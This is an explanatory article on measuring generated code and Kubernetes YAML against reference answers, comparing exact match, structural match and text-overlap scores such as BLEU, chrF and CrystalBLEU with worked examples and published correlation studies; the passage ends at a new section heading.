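# Structural exact match and text-overlap scores for evaluating generated code and configuration

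## Comparing generated code with a reference answer

Large language models write program code, database queries and configuration files, and people who build or choose these models need to evaluate the output. One widespread method is to compare the model's output for each task, called the *candidate*, with a *reference*, an answer taken as correct. A metric turns the comparison into a number. The simplest metrics compare only the text. A *text-overlap score*, such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many characters or word sequences the candidate shares with the reference. Other metrics parse both texts as code and compare their structure, so differences in layout do not affect the score.

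### Why use a reference at all

Users mostly want *functional correctness* from generated code, meaning that the code or configuration does what they asked for when it is run or deployed. The obvious way to check this is to run it against tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes execution as the stronger evidence of correctness, but execution-based metrics can't be used for the many problems that come without tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) lists training AI models and web scraping as tasks for which tests are hard to write, and in such cases many studies compare the code with a reference answer instead.

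Generated code is sometimes compared with a reference answer because running it would require building the larger system it belongs to. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured the energy that 25 openly available models use when they complete code, using two datasets. McEval consists of small self-contained exercises, so they ran the completions against its tests. In RepoBench, the model predicts the next line of a file from a larger repository. Running those lines would have required resolving each repository's dependencies and building complete systems, so they compared the lines with the originals by exact match and by edit similarity, a score that falls as the number of character edits between two strings rises.

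Even when tests exist and run, they can be slow. *CloudEval-YAML* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 1,011 configuration problems, each with a reference answer and a test script, which together took more than 1,200 hours of human work. Comparing all of a model's answers with the references takes 21.9 seconds. Running the tests on one machine takes more than ten hours, over 1,600 times as long, because a test typically has to create a cluster, download software images, apply the configuration and clean up afterwards. With 64 machines, the tests still take most of half an hour.

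Alizadeh and colleagues also give a positive reason for comparing text. A model that completes a line inside an existing project is given code that shows the project's naming patterns and ought to follow them, so it is partly right to penalise a different name. A line that is nearly right also saves the developer some typing. These arguments seem fair for single lines but weaker for a whole function or file, where the writer is free to choose many of the names.

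### A Kubernetes Service and three candidates

Kubernetes is a system that runs applications in containers across a cluster of machines. Its users describe what they want in files called manifests, usually in YAML, a text format for data. Suppose a user asks a model for a Service, the kind of Kubernetes object that makes an application reachable over the network, and the reference is this manifest:

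```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  selector:
    app: web
  ports:
    - port: 80
      targetPort: 8080
```

YAML has three kinds of element. A scalar is a single value, such as `web` or `80`. A mapping is an unordered set of `key: value` pairs with unique keys. A sequence, or list, holds items in a fixed order, each introduced by a dash. Indentation shows how elements are nested. The manifest above is a mapping with four keys. The value of `spec` is another mapping, whose `ports` key holds a list with one item.

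Kubernetes runs applications in Pods, which are groups of one or more containers. Pods are created and removed over time, so a Service gives clients a stable address for reaching them. According to Kubernetes' *Service* documentation, `selector` picks out the Pods by their labels, `port` is the port where the Service accepts traffic, and `targetPort` is the port on the Pods that receives it. We assume that the application's Pods carry the label `app: web` and listen on port 8080, so the reference does what the user wanted.

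Candidate A has the same content with its keys in another order:

```yaml
kind: Service
apiVersion: v1
spec:
  ports:
    - targetPort: 8080
      port: 80
  selector:
    app: web
metadata:
  name: web
```

Key order carries no data in YAML, so Kubernetes creates exactly the same Service.

Candidate B repeats the reference except for one digit:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: web
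spec:
  selector:
    app: web
  ports:
    - port: 80
      targetPort: 8081
```

Kubernetes accepts this file because a Service may send traffic to any target port. The file has *schema validity*, meaning that the target tool allows its keys and value types, whatever the reference contains. But the Service now sends traffic to port 8081 on the Pods, where nothing is listening, so clients cannot connect.

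Candidate C has lost two spaces in front of `app: web`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  selector:
  app: web
  ports:
    - port: 80
      targetPort: 8080
```

This is still well-formed YAML, but `selector` now has no value, which is null in YAML, and `app` is now at the same level as `selector` inside `spec`, where a Service has no such field. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, requests strict validation by default, and according to Kubernetes an unrecognised field then makes the request fail, so the user gets an error and no Service is created. Controllers, the programs that manage a cluster automatically, request only warnings by default, as Kubernetes (2023) notes, so the same file would be accepted. Because the resulting Service has no selector, Kubernetes does not automatically create the records that link it to its Pods, and traffic to the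 Service does not reach them.

### Levels of sameness

Whether a candidate "is the same as" its reference depends on how much difference the evaluator is prepared to ignore.

*Text exact match*, the strictest comparison, is 1 if the candidate and reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. A single added comment or trailing space makes the score 0.

A more forgiving test requires the generated code and the reference to have the same parsed structure. *Parsing* turns a text into the tree or data structure that its language's grammar defines. For a program, the result is a *syntax tree*, in which each node represents a construct and its branches represent the construct's parts. The condition `n <= 0` becomes a comparison node whose parts are the name `n`, the operator and the number 0, however many spaces the programmer typed between them. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large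 Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) parsed model-written Python programs and converted them back into text, which removed comments and odd indentation so that cosmetic changes would not count as real ones.

Parsers discard details that may still matter to people. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, points out that operators record their intentions in a manifest's comments and key order. When evaluating automated edits to Kubernetes files, Davineni therefore parsed the files to decide whether an edit was correct and scored the preservation of formatting separately.

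Two parsed structures can differ but hold the same content under the rules of the language. In YAML, for example, the number eleven can be written as `11`, `0xB` or `0o13`. *Canonicalisation* rewrites a parsed structure by fixed rules, such as sorting the keys of every mapping, so that equivalent variants become identical. The official specification, the YAML Language Development Team's *YAML Ain’t Markup Language (YAML™) version 1.2* (2021), requires a canonical form for every type of scalar and bases its definition of equality on these forms. Two scalars are equal if their types and canonical forms match. Two lists are equal if they have the same type and length, with equal items in each position, and two mappings are equal if they have the same type and the same keys with equal values. *Structural exact match* is 1 if the candidate and reference are identical after parsing and canonicalisation,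 and 0 otherwise.

The boundary between parsing and canonicalisation depends on the tool. YAML's specification describes an intermediate tree that keeps keys in their written order and a later graph that has no key order. Many programs never expose the tree. Xu and colleagues load both files straight into Python dictionaries and test whether the dictionaries are equal, so the comparison ignores key order without an explicit sorting step.

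The most lenient standard requires only that the generated code behave the same as the reference. Miceli Barone and colleagues call two programs equivalent if, on every input, they either both halt with the same output or both fail to halt. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) requires two SQL database queries to return the same result on every possible database. For a manifest, the natural counterpart is that both versions leave the cluster in the same state and serving traffic in the same way.

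Identical strings parse to the same structure, and texts with the same parsed structure have the same canonical form. Texts with the same canonical form are guaranteed to behave the same way only if the canonicalisation rules never give the same form to texts with different meanings.

Software engineers use a similar-looking scale for duplicated code, or code clones, but the resemblance can mislead. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) describes Type-1 clones as differing only in comments and layout, Type-2 clones as also differing in names, types or literal values, Type-3 clones as also having added, removed or modified statements, and Type-4 clones as sharing a function but not syntax. Candidate B, with its wrong port, is a Type-2 clone of the reference manifest because only a literal value has changed. The clone types grade how alike two pieces of code look,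 and Type-2 and Type-3 clones may behave differently from the original. Consistently renaming a local variable and changing a port number both produce Type-2 clones, although only the renaming is harmless.

### Why no program can check behaviour in general

If behaviour is what matters, an evaluator might hope to skip the other levels and test equivalence directly. For general programs that is impossible, and the proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that took any two programs and always answered correctly whether they are equivalent. Pick any program A and any input n, and write two more programs:

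- P ignores its own input, runs A on n, and then returns 1.
- Q returns 1 straight away.

If A halts on n, then P and Q both return 1 on every input, so they are equivalent. If A runs forever on n, P never returns, so they are not equivalent. The checker would therefore determine whether A halts on n. This is the halting problem, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no program solves it for every A and n. So the checker cannot exist, and program equivalence is *undecidable*.

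Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much broader result. No general method can decide from a program whether the set of values it can produce has a given property, if some programs' sets have that property and others' do not. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions. This matters for evaluation because a method can still work for some programs even when none works for all. For example, equivalence of SQL queries is also undecidable in general, but researchers have built provers for restricted kinds of query. Zhong and colleagues object that the representations behind these provers cannot express sorting or floating-point comparisons, both of which appear in the queries that models write.

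Showing that two programs differ is easier, since one input on which they behave differently is enough. Miceli Barone and colleagues give a pair of Fibonacci functions that are identical except that one begins with `if n <= 0` and the other with `if n == 0`. They agree on 0 and every positive number. Given −1, the function with `<=` returns 0, while the function with `==` calls itself on ever smaller numbers until Python's recursion limit or a timeout stops it. The same researchers prove that no program can always find a distinguishing input, even for pairs already known to differ. If both programs halt with different outputs on some input, a long enough search will find it. But a search can fail when the programs differ only on inputs where one of them never halts, because no search can always determine whether a program that is still running will eventually halt.

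*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) defines Type-4 clones as needing only similar functionality, because identical functionality is not decidable.

Comparing two manifests as data avoids these problems because the structures are finite and the comparison ends. The exception is a structure that contains itself, which YAML leaves to each implementation to handle. Comparing the data can't establish whether the manifests behave the same way, because their behaviour depends on software outside the file. For example, Candidate B would work in front of an application that listened on port 8081.

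### False negatives and false positives

A metric produces a *false negative* when it marks a correct candidate wrong, and a *false positive* when it marks a wrong candidate correct.

Text exact match produces many false negatives because any difference in layout, comments or key order makes a correct answer fail. It produces false positives only when the reference itself is wrong. Zhong and colleagues found such a reference in Spider, a widely used collection of questions with reference SQL queries. It selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. No number meets that condition, so the query always returns an empty result, and a model that reproduced it word for word would get full marks.

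Comparing parsed structures removes the false negatives caused by layout and comments, and canonicalisation removes those that its rules cover. Any reasonable set of rules will miss some equivalences. For a column of whole numbers, `AGE > 34` and `AGE >= 35` select the same rows, but a rule that merged them would need to know the column's type. Canonicalisation can also introduce false positives. For example, a rule that sorted every list would treat two lists with the same items as equal even where their order affects how the software behaves.

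Evaluators who compare behaviour can run only a limited number of tests, and their errors tend to be false positives, where incorrect code passes. A test suite with no negative inputs would pass both Fibonacci functions. A query with `AGE > 34` instead of `AGE >= 34` returns the right rows from any database in which nobody is exactly 34.

Even a perfect test of equivalence can still produce false negatives, because a task may allow several choices where the reference contains only one. Xu and colleagues mention a configuration in which either of two releases of the Ubuntu operating system would be acceptable. The two possible files start different software, so the test would reject the one that differs from the reference, although both are correct.

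All of this assumes a metric with a yes-or-no result. Text-overlap scores are graded, and so is a *partial-credit structural score*, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the parsed structure two texts share. Graded scores produce false positives and negatives only once somebody picks a cut-off, so researchers often report how well the scores agree with correctness, either over single outputs (*per-sample correlation*) or over the average scores of whole models (*system-level correlation*). The two correlations can differ, because a metric that misjudges many individual outputs can still rank the models correctly if its errors affect every model about equally.

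## How BLEU and other text-overlap scores are computed on code

BLEU, the most common text-overlap score, comes from machine translation. Papineni and colleagues (2002) designed it as a substitute for human judges, who could take weeks or months to assess a translation system that its developers were changing every day. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by counting shared word sequences. Software engineers adopted the score because, as Eghbali and Pradel (2022) explain in *CrystalBLEU*, it is easy to compute for any programming language and allows automatic evaluation on a large scale.

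### The formula

BLEU first splits the candidate and the reference into tokens, which for prose are roughly words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. The score is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Simple precision is easy to inflate. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so simple precision is 7/7. They therefore *clip* each count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, and the precision falls to 2/7. For each n, the clipped precision is

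$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

where the sum runs over the candidate's different n-grams g. If there are several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

BLEU normally uses n-grams of one to four words. Precision falls as n grows, roughly exponentially in the original experiments, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU instead takes the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. If any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero.

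Precision alone would reward very short answers. The two-word candidate "of the" can have perfect precision against a full sentence. BLEU therefore multiplies by a *brevity penalty*, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

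BLEU's brevity penalty cuts the score of a candidate half as long as its reference to about 37% of what it would otherwise be. Candidates that are too long need no extra penalty because their surplus n-grams already lower the precision. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report it in points.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set. They add up the clipped matches for all sentences, divide by the total number of n-grams, and compute one brevity penalty from the total lengths. To compare BLEU with human judgment, they scored three commercial translation systems and two human translators, and had ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rate the same five. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Both are system-level correlations over only five points, and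 the two human translators scored well above the machines.

According to the same paper, scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement, but the errors should cancel out over a large test set, helped by references from several translators with different styles. Using one reference per sentence gave the same ranking of the five, and the paper concludes that single references may be enough if they don't all come from the same translator. A code benchmark whose references were all written by one team would not meet that condition.

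### Scores for the three manifests

Splitting the Kubernetes manifests at whitespace gives 17 tokens for the reference and for each candidate. A key and its colon form one token, as in `apiVersion:`. Because the lengths are equal, the brevity penalty is 1 for every candidate.

| Candidate | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, keys reordered | 17/17 | 9/16 | 2/15 | 0/14 | 0 |
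| B: wrong target port | 16/17 | 15/16 | 14/15 | 13/14 | 0.94 |
| C: indentation lost | 17/17 | 16/16 | 15/15 | 14/14 | 1.00 |

Candidate B differs from the reference only in its last token, so it loses one matching n-gram of each length. The product of its precisions is 13/17, whose fourth root is 0.935.

Candidate A contains every token of the reference, but in a different order. Nine pairs of adjacent tokens still match, including `kind: Service` and `port: 80`. Only two sequences of three tokens match, `selector: app: web` and `metadata: name: web`, and no sequence of four does, so the score is zero. Candidate C scores 1 because its only error is in the indentation, which splitting at whitespace discards.

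BLEU therefore ranks the candidates in the reverse order of their usefulness to a user. The file that kubectl rejects scores highest, the file that sends traffic to a port where nothing is listening comes second, and the only working file scores lowest.

Evaluators who score single outputs often apply *smoothing*, which keeps one zero precision from making the whole score zero. One method replaces a zero count with a small number. With 0.1 in place of 0, Candidate A's 4-gram precision becomes 0.1/14 and its BLEU about 0.15. Another method adds one to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the single-token one. Candidate A's precisions are then 17/17, 10/17, 3/16 and 1/15, and its BLEU is about 0.29. Both scores are still far below those of the two broken files.

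### Why the score diverges from correctness

Candidate A scores poorly because n-grams record order. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, note that swapping two groups of words in a sentence often leaves its meaning much the same, while a similar swap in a program often makes it invalid. Reordering the entries of a YAML mapping is harmless. BLEU deducts the same amount whether a reordering breaks the code or changes nothing.

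Candidate B scores well because BLEU gives a port number the same weight as any other token. *CFCEval* (2025), a study of security in generated code, also criticizes plain BLEU for ignoring how much a token matters to the way the code works. A token's position does affect the score, because a token in the middle of a file belongs to four 4-grams and the last token to only one. Suppose a model wrote the reference manifest but named the Service `web-svc` instead of `web`. Traffic would still go to the right Pods on the right port, although clients would have to use the new name. The precisions would be 16/17, 14/16, 12/15 and 10/14, and BLEU would be 0.83. The wrong port lowers the score less than the new name does only because it comes at the end of the file.

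*CodeBLEU* (Ren et al., 2020) proposes a composite score that adds structural matching to BLEU. It includes examples of two small programs that get nearly the same BLEU score. One has the wrong type keyword and uses a variable before declaring it, and it scores 75.43 out of 100. The other matches its reference completely in syntax and in the flow of data between variables, and it scores 75.71.

Lost indentation affects Python as well as YAML. Reducing the indentation of a `return` statement can move it out of a loop and change the function's result, but a whitespace tokeniser produces the same tokens as before.

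Renamed identifiers cause the opposite error, a low score for equivalent code. The reference `total = price * count` and the candidate `t = p * n` are equivalent if each program uses its names consistently. But they share only the tokens `=` and `*`, and no pair of adjacent tokens, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero. Evtikhiev and Sokolov mention a partial remedy, renaming all variables in both texts by order of appearance, which turns both lines into `v1 = v2 * v3`.

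Renaming variables by order of appearance can hide real differences when a snippet stands alone. For example, `price - cost` and `cost - price` would both become `v1 - v2`. Renaming suits configuration even less, because many names there refer to something outside the file. The value in `app: web` has to match the label on the Pods, so a rule that accepted any name would hide a mismatch.

Files in the same format also share a lot of text even when they do different things. Suppose the model had answered the request with a valid Service for a different application, a database with the name and label `db` and both ports set to 5432. Every value the user cared about would be wrong, but the standard keys would still match. The precisions would be 13/17, 9/16, 6/15 and 3/14, and the BLEU score would be 0.44, well above Candidate A's zero.

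Evtikhiev and Sokolov found a comparable case in CoNaLa, a dataset of short Python answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The task was to concatenate the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']`. One model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which concatenates nothing and gets the list wrong, and BLEU gave it 48.09 out of 100. They also imagine two models with the same average score. One scores 50 on every task with answers as poor as this one, while the other solves half the tasks, scoring 100 on those and zero on the rest.

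### How settings change a published score

Everything above assumes that whitespace separates tokens, which is a poor assumption for code because spaces are often optional. *CFCEval* notes that a line without spaces becomes a single token, so `total=price*count` and `total = price * count` have no tokens in common. The paper uses a modified tokeniser that separates identifiers, keywords and operators.

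Tokenization also affects the manifests' scores. If each colon is a separate token, the reference has 27 tokens. Candidate A's precisions become 27/27, 19/26, 11/25 and 4/24, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.48 without smoothing. Most of the gain comes from sequences such as `app : web`, which used to be two tokens and are now three. Candidate B's BLEU rises from 0.94 to 0.96.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that BLEU scores for translation differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations. Most of the variation came from how researchers had tokenised and normalised the references, which many papers did not report. Post released SacreBLEU, which processes the references itself so that scores from different papers can be compared. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published results. A 1.8-point difference is large for code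 papers. Evtikhiev and Sokolov observe that authors will claim an improvement when a score rises from 29 to 30, and that they rarely test for statistical significance.

Pooling the counts matters as much as tokenising. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and a model's answers are like Candidate A on one and Candidate B on the other. With whitespace tokens and no smoothing, the two separate scores average 0.47. Corpus BLEU adds the counts first, which gives precisions of 33/34, 24/32, 16/30 and 13/28 and a score of 0.65. Candidate A's zero disappears because Candidate B has plenty of matching 4-grams. Papineni and colleagues expected zeros to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, so their method did not need smoothing. Zeros become a problem when people score outputs one at a time, and Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* says BLEU performs poorly for that use.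 Very short code makes the problem worse. For example, `import os` has only two tokens, so it has no 3-grams or 4-grams, and each implementation needs some rule for that.

Papers seldom make clear which version of BLEU they used. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) found five variants, all reported as BLEU, in research on models that describe code in words. Four score each sentence separately and one pools the corpus. At least three use no smoothing. Many users rely on their software's defaults. According to Hyperskill's *Classic NLP metrics*, a course page, one Python library by default counts up to 4-grams, applies no smoothing and uses a tokeniser called 13a, which was written for prose and splits colons from words. It would give Candidate A a score of 0.48, and the user might never learn that splitting at spaces gives zero.

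A BLEU score for code is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the level of pooling. Small differences between scores from different papers are best ignored.

### ROUGE-L, chrF and edit distance

Other text-overlap scores define a match differently. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe it as oriented towards recall, the share of the reference that the candidate recovers. For Candidate A, the longest such series has seven tokens, for example `kind: Service spec: ports: - port: 80`, so its recall is 7/17, or 0.41. Candidate A scored zero on BLEU but not on ROUGE-L, because ROUGE-L allows gaps.

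chrF works on characters. According to *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024), it computes precision and recall for sequences of one to six characters and averages over the six lengths. It then combines precision and recall into one number. A name that is only partly different still earns some credit, and no tokeniser is needed. Implementations may drop spaces before counting, and if they do, Candidate C again scores 1.

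Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a lower number means a closer match. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022), a study of models that edit existing code, counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. No single edit moves a block, so reordering takes many edits. Turning Candidate A into the reference takes 15 edits, in a file of 17 tokens. Li et al. also report exact match, defined as having the same token sequence as the reference. This is looser than text exact match, and Candidate C would pass if tokens were split on whitespace.

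| Score | A: correct | B: wrong port | C: rejected by kubectl |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | 0.41 | 0.94 | 1 |
| chrF, spaces dropped | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Token edit distance (lower is closer) | 15 | 1 | 0 |

All four scores rank the candidates in the same wrong order. Of the four, chrF penalizes Candidate A least, because reordering changes only the character sequences that cross one of the seven new joins between blocks. Edit distance on raw characters would at least detect Candidate C's error, as two deleted spaces, but it would count Candidate B's as a single changed digit.

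chrF can also reward the wrong characters. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, took the reference `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, a Python call that deletes a folder, and ranked three candidates by their similarity to it. chrF sensibly put `os.rmdir(folder)`, which calls a function that removes folders, in first place. But it ranked the bare expression `(folder)`, which does nothing, above `os.rmdir(f)`, which calls the same function with a different variable name. The example is slightly generous to `os.rmdir`, since that function only removes empty folders, but `os.rmdir(f)` is plainly more useful than `(folder)`. The useless expression comes out ahead of it because it repeats the variable name.

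### CrystalBLEU

Eghbali and Pradel set out to fix one of these faults, the overlap between unrelated files. Programming languages are wordy and programmers follow conventions, so two pieces of Java share many n-grams just by being Java. They call these *trivially shared n-grams*, and CrystalBLEU leaves them out of the count. The instructions in the *CrystalBLEU* code repository amount to four steps:

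1. Tokenise a corpus of code in the language concerned.
2. Count all its n-grams of length 1 to 4 together.
3. Take the k most frequent, with k set to 500 in the example.
4. Compute BLEU as usual, ignoring every n-gram on that list.

The formula given in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) removes the listed n-grams from both the numerator and the denominator of each precision, so boilerplate in the candidate neither raises nor lowers the precision, whether or not it matches the reference.

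Suppose the list for the manifests holds every n-gram made up entirely of the fixed parts of a simple Service file, such as `apiVersion: v1 kind: Service`. The database Service that scored 0.44 then scores zero, because each of its remaining n-grams contains a wrong value. Candidate B matches 3 of the 4 remaining single tokens, 6 of 7 pairs, 8 of 9 triples and 10 of 11 runs of four. Its score drops from 0.94 to 0.85 because the wrong port affects a larger share of the remaining n-grams. Candidate A still scores zero and Candidate C still scores 1.

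Eghbali and Pradel tested CrystalBLEU on two existing datasets and on a new one of programs from ShareCode, a programming contest site. Programs in the new dataset count as equivalent if they solve the same problem and pass the site's tests. Zhou and colleagues, who later used the same data, give its size as 6,958 Java and C++ programs for 278 problems. Eghbali and Pradel measured *distinguishability*, the average score for pairs from the same problem divided by the average for pairs from different problems. A metric that scores both kinds of pair the same on average gets 1. They report that CrystalBLEU separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code. When Zhou and colleagues ran the metrics, CrystalBLEU reached 5.96 on the Java programs, against 2.36 for BLEU and 1.44 for CodeBLEU. Its lead was larger on the C++ programs,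 at 6.94 against 2.51 and 1.42.

The experiment is good evidence that removing boilerplate works as intended. It is weaker evidence that CrystalBLEU can judge generated code, partly because distinguishability is easy to inflate, as Zhou and colleagues showed. If every same-problem pair scored 0.6 and every other pair 0.3, the ratio would be 2, and squaring all the scores would raise it to 4 without changing how the pairs rank. Zhou and colleagues pushed their own metric's distinguishability to 120,000 by raising its scores to a high power. CrystalBLEU lowers the scores of unrelated pairs, which are the denominator of the ratio, so some of its lead may come from the same kind of inflation.

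The choice of pairs is also a problem. The dissimilar programs solved different tasks, whereas a model's wrong answer is usually an attempt at the right task and often looks very similar to the reference. Ebrahim and Joy (2026) report in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* that when Dristi and Dwyer tested such cases, CrystalBLEU failed to separate pairs that looked alike but behaved differently.

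A Java example from Zhou and colleagues shows how this happens. The reference searches a list and returns the position of a target element, or −1 if it is missing. One candidate uses the same style of loop but returns only true or false. The other loops with an index and returns the correct position. Both BLEU and CrystalBLEU score the first candidate higher because its loop copies the reference's wording, which is too specific to count as boilerplate.

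CrystalBLEU scores also depend on k, the number of frequent n-grams ignored, and on the corpus those n-grams come from. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which evaluated generated driving scenarios, used the k of 500 recommended in the CrystalBLEU paper and cites 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* used 50. Li et al. took the frequent n-grams from the training sets of their own datasets. CrystalBLEU scores based on different n-gram lists are no more comparable than BLEU scores based on different tokenisers. Researchers have also begun to use the metric on YAML. For example, in *CIgrate*, Hossain and Ghaleb (2025) had models translate build configurations from one service's format to another's. The recommended range for Java and C++ gives little guidance for YAML. A frequent n-gram can also be important.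 If `port: 80` is common enough in the corpus to be ignored, CrystalBLEU gives a candidate no credit for getting that port right.

Ebrahim and Joy tested CrystalBLEU on detecting plagiarism in student and contest programs, a task closer to what it measures. They first removed comments, extra whitespace and import statements, which shortened the programs by 12 to 20% on average. CrystalBLEU was then better overall than Dolos, a dedicated plagiarism detector, at ranking copied pairs above independent ones, though Dolos had been ahead before the clean-up. Shared wording is good evidence of copying, but generated code that closely resembles the reference may still fail because of the few tokens that differ.

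## How closely text-overlap scores track correct program code

Constructed examples show that BLEU can score a broken file above a working one, but not how often this happens with real model output. To measure that, researchers score a batch of outputs, judge the same outputs by a more reliable method, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the score and the judgement rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means a higher score does not predict better code. For BLEU on program code, published correlations range from −0.13 to 0.97. The studies compared different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

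### Early studies with human graders

In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) studied software translated from Java to C#. They collected 34,209 pairs of methods from nine open-source projects that developers had ported by hand, ran three translation systems on the Java versions, and randomly sampled 375 outputs from each system. A developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared each output with the Java original and the human C# version, then graded it from 0 (useless) to 4 (same functionality). BLEU's rank correlation with the grades was 0.523, 0.570 and 0.658 for the three systems, an average of 0.583.

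BLEU scores are related to code correctness, but only loosely. Outputs with a BLEU of about 0.75 received ratings from 1 to 4. One method scored 0.673 even though it could not compile, because it had an opening brace in the middle of an argument list. A correct method scored only 0.4 because it looped with an index where the reference used a `foreach` loop, and a missing space before a bracket changed its tokens.

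Tran and colleagues also built a deliberately bad system by shuffling phrases in another system's output while keeping the BLEU score the same. The average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, or about one grade on the original scale. The experiment shows that systems with equal BLEU scores can differ greatly in quality, but not how often they do, because no real system shuffles its output like this.

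*CodeBLEU* reports much higher correlations, calculated across whole systems instead of single outputs. It covers three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. Ten judges graded 50 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average grade was 0.967 for writing, 0.940 for translation and 0.923 for bug fixing.

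Each of these correlations is based on only three or four systems. To pass the usual 5% significance test, a correlation must exceed 0.95 with four points and 0.997 with three. Only the correlation for writing passes. The one for bug fixing may also be an error, since the system scores printed in the paper give 0.98, which would not pass either.

The same data give two more reasons for caution. Text exact match, the crudest metric, correlated with the grades at 0.912, 0.968 and 0.999, higher than BLEU on two of the three tasks. A given BLEU score also corresponded to different grades on different tasks. The bug-fixing systems all scored above 90 out of 100, yet their average grades were between 1.4 and 2.0, while the best system for writing methods scored 26 and got a grade of 3.1. A bug fix usually changes only a small part of a function, so a system that returned the buggy code almost untouched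 would still match most of the reference.

### How large a difference between models has to be

Evtikhiev and Sokolov studied whole models more carefully, asking how far apart two models' scores must be before human graders agree about which model is better. They ran five models on 472 tasks from CoNaLa, the dataset of short Python answers, and had 16 programmers grade the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Each answer received about 4.5 grades.

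BLEU did not reflect the largest improvement in the set. The graders' scores, rescaled to 100, were 59.9 for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 40.1 for the next best model. The BLEU scores were nearly identical, at 33.0 for Codex and 33.1 for the other model. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, separated the two, at 42.8 and 32.7.

Five models make only ten pairs, which is too few for statistics. The researchers therefore created synthetic models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's answers with answers that had better or worse grades. This produced 81 different models. For each pair, they tested whether the difference was significant at the 95% level, both by the metric and by the human grades. The table gives the share of pairs in which the difference was significant by the metric but not confirmed by the human grades.

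| Gap between the two models, in points | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 15.1% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 to 10 | 12.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The low figures in the top row are misleading. Most BLEU gaps under two points were not significant, so those pairs are missing from the table. The remaining pairs are probably a model and a lightly edited copy of itself, where every change went in the same direction. When the BLEU difference was not significant, the graders still found a significant one in 85.5% of pairs. Equal BLEU scores are therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

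Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend a score gap of at least five points on CoNaLa before claiming that one model is better than another. In their data, however, BLEU gaps of five to ten points still disagreed with the graders in 12% of cases, so 95% agreement requires a BLEU gap of about ten points. ROUGE-L and chrF reach 95% agreement at five points.

They repeated the exercise on Hearthstone, a dataset of Python classes that describe the cards of a computer game, and recommend a minimum gap of two points there. Again, the recommended gap is not enough for BLEU, which disagreed with the graders in 24% of pairs two to four points apart and in 27% of pairs further apart. The Hearthstone evidence is weak because the dataset has only 66 test tasks and all 29 models derive from two real ones. BLEU scored one of the real models five points above the other, while the graders could not tell them apart,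 and many of the synthetic pairs presumably reflect that disagreement.

These thresholds don't carry over to a new dataset, but they show that a one-point rise in BLEU proves little, even if it is statistically significant.

### Comparisons with tests

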